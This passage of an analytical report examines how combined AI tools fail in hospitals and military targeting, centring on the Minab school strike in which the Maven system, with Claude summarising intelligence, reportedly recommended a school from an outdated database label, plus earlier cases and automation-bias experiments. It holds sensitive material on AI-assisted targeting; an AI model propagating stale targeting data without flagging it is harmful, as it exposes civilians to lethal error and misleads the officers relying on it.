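*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, from June 2026, reviews the earlier remedies and finds problems with each. A hospital could hide the predictions for a random group of patients and measure accuracy there, but once doctors rely on a tool, hiding its warnings may put those patients at risk. It could watch death rates instead, but these also change with the season, doctors' trust in the tool and the quality of treatment. Adding treatment to the model as an input can make the distortion worse, because sicker patients get more treatment and the model may learn that treatment is a sign of danger. One statistical alarm for declining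 accuracy becomes less effective as doctors trust the tool more, which is when the distortion is greatest.

The paper proposes to estimate what would have happened without the tool. Let *P(D | A)* be the share of flagged patients who die, *P(A)* the share of all patients whom the tool flags, and *CE* the change in the overall death rate that the tool causes. The share of alarms that would have been right without treatment is then

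$$P(D \mid A) - \frac{CE}{P(A)}.$$

In the example, the tool lowers the death rate from 10% to 5.5%, so *CE* is −0.045. The formula gives 0.167 + 0.045/0.27 = 0.333, which restores the true figure of one third. A similar formula restores the sensitivity of 90%.

The hospital can't observe *CE* directly, because other things change after it introduces a tool. So the researchers calculate it from the effect of the treatment and the number of patients who receive it before and after the tool is introduced. If nobody received the treatment before, 27% of patients receive it now, and it lowers their risk of death by 16.7 percentage points on average, the death rate falls by 0.27 × 16.7, or 4.5 points.

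In the paper's simulations, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% of its value when the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, while the corrected figures stayed close to the true values. The correction still worked in a simulation that added another source of treatment, such as a new blood test or a second predictive model, because it compares the ward with how it would have been without either tool.

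This method improves on comparing alarms with deaths, but it requires the hospital to know how well the treatment works for the patients who get it. No test can prove that the hospital has accounted for every reason why some patients get treated and others don't. The method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, whereas many intensive-care tools update their predictions all day. So far it has worked in simulation, and the next step would be a trial on a ward where several tools are running.

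### Incidents in working systems

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) sorts 150 incidents that engineers reported from systems in use, though not in hospitals, into 23 kinds of failure. The largest group, with 38 incidents, was retrieving the wrong information. The rest were spread fairly evenly across failures in generating text, using tools, coordinating the work and passing data between programs.

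In one incident, a routine job rebuilt a search index with a new model while the part that encoded users' questions kept the old one. Each part ran normally, but most of the documents the search returned no longer matched the question. The system wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained. Paul and Nandy counted this sort of silent decline in 51% of the incidents. It took 4.2 days on average to detect, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. In 34% of the incidents, a failure in one component grew as it passed through others.

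The data sources limit what these percentages can show. Of the 150 incidents, 97 came from the public records of 12 open-source projects, mostly tools that programmers use to build applications. The other 53 are anonymous reports from a small number of organisations, and nothing identifies any of them as a hospital. Paul and Nandy included an incident only if at least two AI components were interacting, somebody had documented the cause, and users had noticed the failure or it had set off an alert. So the collection can't show how often combined systems fail or whether they fail more than single models do. It also leaves out silent failures that nobody has found, so the true average delay is probably longer than 4.2 days.

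At least one of the anecdotes should also be treated with caution. Paul and Nandy describe a confidence threshold that changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between two programs and then failed a strict comparison. Ordinary software stores such numbers to about 16 significant digits and would treat these two as identical, so either something else caused the failure or some details in their account are wrong.

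#### Containing a failure

Paul and Nandy also built a system of six components and introduced one fault for each of their 23 kinds of failure, 100 times each, with and without various protections. A circuit breaker, which stops calls to a component after repeated errors and supplies a fallback answer, cut the average number of components that a failure reached from 3.8 to 0.4. Isolation gives each component its own memory and share of other resources, so that one overloaded component can't use up what the others need. It reduced the proportion of simultaneous requests that a failure affected from 78% to 28%. Checks on the quality of what passes between components caught 73% of silent declines.

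These results are good, but they come from one small test system, and the researchers chose the faults and designed the protections largely to handle them. The circuit breaker opened after five failures in 30 seconds, which suits a busy website. A fracture classifier may see only a few patients an hour, and nobody knows it has failed until a radiologist checks its work. It would need a different trigger, such as a rise in the share of its labels that radiologists correct.

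Tools that are isolated in this sense can still share a record, which prevents copying errors. The triage tool can read the fracture label, but it should also be able to work without it. If the classifier is down or suspect, the triage tool can mark the fracture type as unknown and send the patient to a nurse. In the Stanford experiment, a rule that let the diagnostician return a case marked "not enough information" might have prevented many of the 165 invented results, though nobody has tested this.

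### How little is known about patients

Bedi and colleagues used the records of patients whom doctors had already treated, as did the ClinEdge test of shared errors, and the interference study simulated its treatments. These studies show that tools can combine badly, but not that this has harmed any patient. There is very little published evidence of such harm.

Two real events come close to being examples of this problem. According to ACP Internist, the first wave of COVID-19 changed the pattern of sepsis alerts at hospitals, and one hospital temporarily switched its alerts off. The cause was a change in the patients, and the account mentions no injuries. Morris and colleagues cite Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for advising on cancer treatment. The MD Anderson cancer centre in Texas ended its partnership with IBM because of problems with integration and a poor match with real clinical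 data. The cancelled project used a great deal of money and effort, but it isn't an example of patient injury.

People who work with these systems expect problems. Besides failure cascades, Macrae describes a "learning lag", in which an organisation uses a technology faster than it can analyse the resulting surprises. But about half of the 35 people he interviewed were regulators or worked in national governance, and he interviewed them between 2019 and 2021, when most of the advanced tools read images one at a time.

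Few cases of harm have been documented, but this is weak evidence of safety because such harm would be very hard to see. Suppose that 2% of emergency patients get worse while they wait, and that a poor combination of tools raises this to 2.2%. In a department with 80,000 patients a year, that is 160 more people, each of whom would look like one of the 1,600 who would have got worse anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, the hospital would need to compare about 80,000 patients from before the tools were combined with about 80,000 from after. Collecting the second group would take a year, and the hospital would probably update several of the tools in that time.

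## Whether people catch the errors in a combined military targeting picture

A missile that hits the wrong building leaves wreckage and witnesses, whereas combined tools can harm hospital patients without anyone noticing. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American officers had planned attacks in that campaign with the Maven Smart System, which brings AI tools and older intelligence records together in one display. Under American doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike each target, so people had a chance to notice that one of the targets was a school.

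### What Maven joins and where people approve

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to train software to find objects in drone footage. Google pulled out in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir stepped in. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two main parts. One is a set of computer-vision models that search images and video for people and vehicles. The other is the Maven Smart System, a single display that combines drone, radar and satellite feeds with written reports.

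By 2026 the display drew on more than 150 sources, according to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Kalinin, 2026), a Russian-language account of a Bloomberg investigation. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it, as Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Maven can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and work out details from fuel to munitions. An officer plans a strike by clicking and dragging, and work that used to take hours or days takes minutes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven in Iran to identify top-priority targets and to help choose the weapons.

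Maven is therefore a merger, a chain and a shared record. It merges sensor reports into one picture, passes the results to tools that rank targets and match them with weapons, and reads from databases that other parts of the military maintain. An error can enter at any of these points.

The only public figures on the vision models' accuracy are in Air Force Times, from Pentagon data released in 2024. Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and fewer than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts identified 84%. The models have probably improved since then. The figures matter most for moving objects such as vehicles, whereas the Minab school was a deliberate target, the military term for a fixed site that planners had selected in advance.

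Albergotti and *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's account of *Los Angeles Times* reporting, describe several points where people can stop a strike on a deliberate target.

1. Analysts put the site on a list that US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, has built up over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list.
2. One or two days before the strike, reviewers look at the target again. If something seems odd, they can ask for software that compares satellite images and looks for changes.
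3. A commander can order target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind the target is accurate. This step is optional.
4. A commander decides whether to strike.

These apparently separate chances to catch a mistake can all depend on one old database entry, as the three reports did in the launcher example. The image-comparison software provides a different kind of evidence, but it runs only after a person has noticed something wrong.

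### How a school stayed on the target list

The building once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images in *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (Amnesty International, 2026) show that the site was a single walled compound with guard posts in October 2013. By October 2016, new walls separated two buildings from the rest, three gated entrances had been added, and two of the guard posts were gone. Chennamkulath (2026) adds in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that a playground and sports markings were visible years before the attack.

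The main American database for developing targets, MIDB, continued to list the site as a Guard facility. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in information. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to MIDB. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times without updating the database. An automated replacement for MIDB is years late, although in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

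The correction therefore existed for almost seven years in a place where the people choosing targets did not look. The radiologist's free-text note in the emergency department failed in the same way.

The Decoder also cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery was seven years old. Its age alone doesn't explain the error well, because Amnesty International's pictures show that the walls and gates separating the school from the base were already standing in October 2016. If the reported age is right, the planners had an image from 2019 that showed this separation, and they didn't see what it meant. Albergotti explains how a reviewer could miss it. A wall inside a military compound looks ordinary unless you know it is new, so a reviewer who doesn't compare the image with an older one has little reason to doubt the label.

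Sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in important databases that intelligence about possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets and prompted them to verify old intelligence again. It is still unclear whether anyone ordered the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign.

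Fewer specialists were available to look for civilians. In *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, by the Associated Press, Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, said that cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had stopped the office's work on no-strike lists, which record protected sites such as schools and hospitals. He also said the list was well known to be out of date while he worked there, so the cuts removed a chance to repair it more than a working safeguard. Bloomberg's sources said that the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had shrunk by about 90% and Centcom's from ten people to one, and that nobody on Centcom's team checked the site. In a report carried by TribLIVE, Centcom spokesman Tim Hawkins denied that only one person had the job but would not give another number.

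According to The Decoder, Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and American forces hit over 3,000 in the first days. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, Maven took in the school's old label and recommended the site for attack on the first day. Kalinin adds that some Centcom staff expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. It isn't clear that Maven had this function.

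The strike came on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The Associated Press found that before the missiles arrived, teachers had heard about the bombing of Tehran and phoned parents to collect their children. Checking the site again that morning might well have shown children, just as Amnesty International's image from 1 December 2025 shows people in front of the building.

### What is established and what anonymous officials say

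Much of this account comes from anonymous sources, often through one news organisation. Some parts are much better supported than others.

| Claim | Basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The school had its own walls and gates by October 2016 | Satellite images published by Amnesty International | Anyone can inspect the images |
| American missiles hit it | A UN fact-finding mission, and officials describing the Pentagon's preliminary finding | Strong, though President Trump has cast doubt on it |
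| An analyst noted the change in 2019, but the target database did not | Officials speaking to the *Los Angeles Times*, Bloomberg and the Associated Press | Three outlets agree, but no document is public |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | CNN's sources | One outlet |
| Maven recommended the site, and staff trusted it too much | Bloomberg's sources | One outlet |
| One person was left on Centcom's civilian-harm team | Bloomberg's sources | Centcom denies it |

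If the news outlets all talked to the same few officials, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Even so, the finding about the analyst is the best supported claim about what happened inside the military. The official who spoke to the Associated Press said the information had not spread far enough among intelligence and military staffs, and the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

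Estimates of the death toll range from 157 to 182. The lower end has the best evidence because Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168, and the UN mission also reported 157 dead. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) gives at least 165, and *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gives at least 175. The highest figure adds the 168 children and 14 adults that Cohen attributes to Iranian state media, but the Associated Press treats the state media's 168 as the total.

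The Pentagon has a report that could settle many of these points. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial inquiry had found American forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Cohen reports that an officer from outside Centcom submitted findings to the command in April. By early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence, although one official said the investigation was meant to replace it. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections, and as of 23 October the Pentagon had announced no release date. The main official finding in public is the UN mission's, which attributes the strike to two American cruise missiles and finds reasonable grounds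 to believe it was a war crime, but does not settle how the site was chosen.

### The dispute over whether AI contributed

Albergotti argues that people made this mistake and that AI would have been unlikely to make it. Analysts missed changes in the imagery and public information about the school, including Iranian business listings, that an internet search or a closer look at the images could have revealed. He adds that the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while people had probably put this compound on a list long before. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. It also reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other programs were to blame.

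Bloomberg's account differs from Albergotti's on the later steps. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven received a wrong label for the building and turned it into a recommendation, so it propagated an error but did not introduce one. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software caused the strike. Its position is compatible with Bloomberg's account, since Maven may have worked as intended.

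Whether Maven made the strike more likely depends on what officers would have done without it. A few more hours to notice the mistake would probably have changed very little, since the entry had been wrong for more than nine years, counting from the October 2016 image, and nobody had corrected it. A slower process would have helped only if somebody had used the extra time to look for changes.

Misplaced trust is a more plausible way for Maven to have contributed. An officer who expects the software to flag stale intelligence will assume that unflagged intelligence is current. But if the software never checks the age of its sources, it leaves current and stale entries alike unflagged, so a missing flag is no evidence that an entry is current. However, CNN's sources say that warnings did exist and that senior commanders bypassed them. Both accounts can be true, for example if the alerts appeared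 in the platform where staff prepared targets and others later saw only Maven's recommendations. They require different remedies, though, because a new warning in Maven would do little to stop a commander who had already decided to ignore warnings.

Albergotti's best point is that software that compares images might have caught the new walls. He doubts that human reviewers with outdated information had much chance of doing so. This is a good reason to use such software on every target, but the possible benefit of software that wasn't used doesn't show that the AI in use that day was harmless.

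### Earlier cases

Military systems combined information long before Maven, and several of their worst errors happened while a person was supposed to be deciding.

#### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system combined radar returns and identification signals on shared displays. It recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. They had also linked it to a military identification signal that probably came from another aircraft. The ship fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. The Navy's investigation concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part.

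The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats and expected an air attack, and people read the display in a way that matched their expectations. Automation bias does not explain the error, because the crew contradicted the system's correct data.

Later researchers have proposed that data fusion added to the confusion. The *Vincennes* and another American ship had given the airliner different track numbers. When the ships' systems recognised that both tracks were the same aircraft, they kept the other ship's number, and the *Vincennes*'s number passed to an American plane that was descending far away. Anyone who then looked up the old number would have received accurate data about that plane instead of the airliner.

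#### Patriot missiles, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both people aboard. The battery's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet gave no working reply to the battery's identification signal, and the battery still lacked the equipment for its data link to headquarters. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

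The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed out how lopsided the numbers were. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main campaign, while Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles. Suppose the software mistakes only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile and correctly classifies every real missile. It will then raise about four false alarms and nine true ones, so the chance that an alarm is false is

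$$\frac{4.1}{4.1 + 9} \approx 31\%.$$

A crew could reasonably trust software that classifies 99.99% of friendly aircraft correctly, yet about a third of its missile alarms would still be wrong. The same reasoning applies less strongly to Minab. Very few entries on a target list will be schools, so a reviewer may approve hundreds of correct entries before reaching one that should stop the strike.

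#### Lavender, 2024

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Another program, The Gospel, recommended buildings as targets, and a third, Where's Daddy?, raised an alert when a marked person entered the family home. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly confirming that the person was a man. The officers said a check of a sample had found Lavender wrong about 10% of the time.

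The army denied this account. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

If the officers were right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people as militants (10% of 37,000), and the check they described, however long it took, could have removed only the women among them. Combining the tools also adds a new error. Where's Daddy? might correctly report that a man had come home, but he could leave before the bomb arrived while his family stayed. The officers said that this had happened. Lavender's 10% error rate doesn't include such cases, because it counts only mistakes about who is a militant.

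### The Somalia analysis

A few famous disasters can't show whether combined targeting systems cause more civilian harm on average. Shabibi tried to answer that question for Somalia in an analysis that Airwars published with The Intercept on 18 November 2026. The analysis relies on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which reports that the military brought Maven's AI to Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed, in December 2017. It found that civilian harm increased when the AI was introduced, and it found no evidence that Maven had reduced that harm.

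The military keeps secret which strikes Maven aided, so Shabibi could compare what happened before and after the AI arrived, but not strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, and American strikes there became much more frequent over the next two years. Either change could increase civilian harm even without AI. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, so Somalia is also a poor guide to places with stricter rules.

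The result weighs against the claim that more precise detection brings safer strikes. If Maven had greatly reduced civilian deaths, we might expect some sign of it even in rough data, unless the looser rules hid the benefit. To separate the software's effect from that of the rules, researchers would need the classified record of which strikes used Maven, along with the number of strikes and the kind of target in each period.

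Shabibi also describes a strike in which a correct detection may have led to deaths. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Even if Barakat was telling the truth, Maven's detection was correct, because there was a vehicle. But detecting a vehicle doesn't identify the people inside, and drawing attention to it during a raid makes it seem more threatening.

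### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments have produced two forms of automation bias. A person may follow bad advice from a machine, or may fail to act on a problem because the machine gave no warning.

Qazi and colleagues tested the first form in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others. Their training did not fully protect them from the errors, even though they could also consult other sources and were free to reject the advice.

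A 2024 experiment by Holbrook and colleagues is closer to targeting. In a simulated drone mission, 558 people briefly saw images marked as enemies or allies, then had to recall which was which. A robot or similar machine then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in about two thirds of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The participants were not soldiers, and they saw the images so briefly that some doubt was sensible, but they still let random advice change their decisions about whether to kill.

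In a 2024 study, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly reluctant to use it, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. Among people who knew more, this overreliance levelled off. An army that gives thousands of new users a short course on Maven may therefore create the group most likely to trust it too much.

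Job experience helps people catch errors, but not enough. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists 50 breast X-rays, each with a category that supposedly came from AI. Some of the categories were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
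| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the advice was good, so a hospital or an army that looked only at ordinary cases would see no benefit from experience. More experienced radiologists did better when the advice was wrong, but even the most experienced were then wrong more often than right.

The second form of automation bias resembles what Bloomberg's sources describe at Centcom. In a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored gauges in a flight simulator, and some had a program that was supposed to alert them to problems. Students with the program noticed 59% of the problems it missed, while students without it noticed 97% of the same problems, although both groups had the same accurate gauges.

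Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and that reviewers catch errors at those rates. Reviewers without the program would miss 0.3 wrong targets on average, and reviewers with it would miss 4.1. The program could still be worth having if it catches most wrong targets by itself. But if it catches none and reviewers believe that it catches them, they will miss more than ten times as many wrong targets as they would without it. These rates come from students watching gauges, so they illustrate the danger but don't predict how many errors an officer would miss.

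The students in the experiments could see the gauges that contradicted the program, but in the Minab case the officers reviewing targets apparently could not see the 2019 note, because it was in another system. Automation bias may explain why nobody went looking for contrary evidence, but even a perfectly sceptical officer who read only the target database would have seen the site listed as a Guard facility.

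### Whether more connection or more time would have helped

Advocates of data fusion can cite the unlinked note, and critics of tightly coupled systems can cite the rush. The cases suggest that fusing the data and loosening the coupling would each have prevented only some of these errors.

| What went wrong | Would connecting more systems have stopped it? | Would more checking time have stopped it? |
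|---|---|---|
| Minab: the 2019 note stayed outside the target database | Very probably, if the link updated the entry or flagged the conflict | Only if a reviewer had searched the other tool |
| Minab: Maven received the old label | No, a faster link would only deliver it sooner | Yes, if the reviewer had compared images or searched the internet |
| Minab: commanders reportedly bypassed warnings | No, the warnings had already arrived | Yes, if they had used it to verify the intelligence |
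| *Vincennes*: the crew misread a climbing aircraft | No, and merging tracks may have added to the confusion | Possibly, since the aircraft would have kept climbing |
| Patriot: the software mistook a jet for a missile | Possibly, if headquarters had recognised the jet | Probably, because the classification would have changed |
| Lavender, as the officers described it | No | Only with a better check than whether the person was a man |
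| Barisha, if the men were farm workers | Only if some source knew who was in the vehicle | Possibly, by watching where it went |

The checking needed for Minab would have taken a modest amount of time. If an analyst needs half an hour to check one site using recent images, old images and a web search, checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 42 analysts. Centcom could also have spread the work over many months, because it had compiled the list long before the war. Finding enough analysts might be harder. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

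Software could reduce the work further. The Decoder mentions a proposal to compare each target automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 sites are schools or hospitals, and that the comparison flags 9 of them and 5% of the rest, or about 50 others. Checking all the flagged sites at half an hour each would take about 29 hours, or a day for three analysts. This adds a connection, but to a source that does not depend on the military's own records. Comparing the targets with a database that had copied its labels from MIDB would flag nothing.

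The proposal works only if people take the flags seriously, and that depends partly on how many there are. If most entries in a database are old, most will carry a warning about their age. Suppose that such a warning appears on 95% of wrong entries and 70% of correct ones. Its likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.70} \approx 1.4,$$

compared with 18 for the map comparison. A commander who sees the age warning on 700 targets learns very little about which of them is a school, and may well stop reading it. That would not justify ignoring the warnings at Minab, since a database in which most entries are out of date is a reason to check before using it. But it suggests that Centcom would gain more from a few specific flags, such as "this address appears in a list of schools", than from another general warning that intelligence may be old.

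## Who answers for a decision built from many tools

A specific warning helps only if somebody has the job of acting on it. After an accident in a combined system, people often discover that nobody had that job, or that several people each thought it was someone else's. People who ask who is responsible may be asking which part caused the error, who deserves blame, or who should pay the victims, and these questions can have different answers.

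In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's software kept changing its classification of her, and that its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They also found that the safety driver was looking at her phone and that Uber had supervised its drivers badly. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, before the investigators finished.

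Tracing an error means looking for anything that, if different, would have prevented it. Blame also depends on what each person knew, should have found out and could have done. Compensation need not depend on tracing or blame. A society can decide that a company should pay simply because it earns money from the product and can insure against the risk.

### How responsibility gets lost

The political scientist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 paper, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected always blaming the person at the top, who may have known very little, and also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, which lets each member off. He preferred to ask whether each person contributed to the outcome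 and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. In a combined system nearly everyone can plead ignorance, since each person saw only one part, but this should not excuse those who ought to have found out more.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She added that programmers treat bugs as inevitable, that people blame the computer, and that software companies claim ownership of their products while refusing liability for them. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors, missing safety hardware, cryptic error messages and the maker's slow response all contributed. Nissenbaum wanted makers to pay for harm from defective software even without proof of fault, but she kept compensation separate from accountability.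 Paying a victim's family does not settle who is accountable for the death, and several people can each be fully accountable for it.

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody is to blame for some errors of learning machines, because the maker can't predict what the machine will learn and the operator can't control it closely enough. The argument might extend to tools that don't learn, because their interactions can be just as hard to predict. Few hospitals would have guessed that the best gatherer, interpreter and diagnostician in the Stanford experiment would perform poorly together. But a hospital that knows of that result and still buys tools on their separate scores can't say that nobody could have known.

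Blame can also fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, argues that a human operator with little control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for it, which protects the technology and its makers. The Uber driver fits this description only in part, because she was looking at a phone. But Uber had also given her a job that people do badly, watching a machine that almost never requires intervention.

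Many military lawyers and medical regulators reply that there is no gap in responsibility, because a person chose to use the tool. The Pentagon's law of war manual places the duties on people, not weapons. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, said similarly in 2024 that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding properly to its advice. This argument is convincing about the choice to use a tool, since a commander who relies on software without asking what it checks has knowingly taken a risk. It is less convincing about each of the tool's outputs, because a doctor who gets forty recommendations an hour and can't see what they are based on is responsible for them mostly in a formal sense.

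### What the parties said about Minab

Each organisation connected with the Minab strike described its own part in a way that left the decisive check to somebody else.

Palantir's position is the most explicit. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson telling Bloomberg that Palantir "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of what goes into Maven. A company can reasonably disclaim data it did not collect. Disclaiming responsibility for identifying deficiencies is more troubling, because some Centcom staff reportedly expected Maven to identify them. If both accounts are right, those staff were relying on the software for a check that the company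 expected them to do themselves.

Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Palantir later added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence, look for reasons to disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies. They have reportedly already caught some anomalies. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, treats this as a repair of the gap that contributed to the strike. That seems right, but the repair is weak evidence of fault. American courts generally refuse to accept a later repair as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. The update does suggest that such a check was technically possible. By November Palantir was emphasising civilian protection, according to Time's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Selling a check for bad intelligence will make it harder for the company to argue next time that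 finding bad intelligence is not its job.

The Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the outdated label. Its spokesperson deferred to the Pentagon, and Centcom declined to comment on the preliminary findings, CNN reported in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times in March that it was still unclear who had failed to verify the data. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official's account suggests how this could happen. Specialists designate a target years ahead, under layers of oversight, but the entry may then go unreviewed until a strike is under consideration. The specialists can therefore expect a later check to catch any changes, while the officers planning the strike can expect that years of oversight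 have made the entry sound.

Pentagon officials have said little publicly except that the investigation continues, though Torpey reports that some personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. One official told Cohen that the delay arose because the failures went back years and involved many layers of possible missteps, which makes the number of people involved a reason for not yet naming anyone. That explanation may be true, but Cohen's other sources said Centcom had restricted access to what it learned from interviews with those involved, which kept the information from commanders who were still planning strikes. President Trump said he did not think a conclusive report was possible.

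Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that the company did not know exactly how the military had used its models. He still thought the military had followed Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026) points out that these statements are hard to reconcile, since a company that doesn't know how its model was used can't know whether anyone followed the principle. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) accuses Amodei of shifting the blame to an unnamed human, which is close to Elish's complaint. Amodei may well be right that an officer approved the strike. But the principle is a weak safeguard if an officer can satisfy it by approving a recommendation within seconds, without seeing what the recommendation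 depends on.

Blaming people in general doesn't help either. Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists, which comes close to blaming nobody. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks leaders mistook speed and scale for victory. Whoever ordered an opening assault on more than 1,000 targets in a day also decided, in effect, how much checking each target would get.

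Thompson's problem of many hands fits this case much better than Matthias's responsibility gap. The gap fits badly because nothing made public so far shows a learning machine doing something nobody could have predicted, and government auditors had criticised the database in 2020. This assessment could change if the unreleased report shows that a language model invented or altered information about the site.

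### The law of targeting

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis written within weeks of the strike, explains that under the law of war, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military. Human Rights Watch (2026) adds that they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available, but the school was a fixed building, and anyone could see its playground in commercial satellite images.

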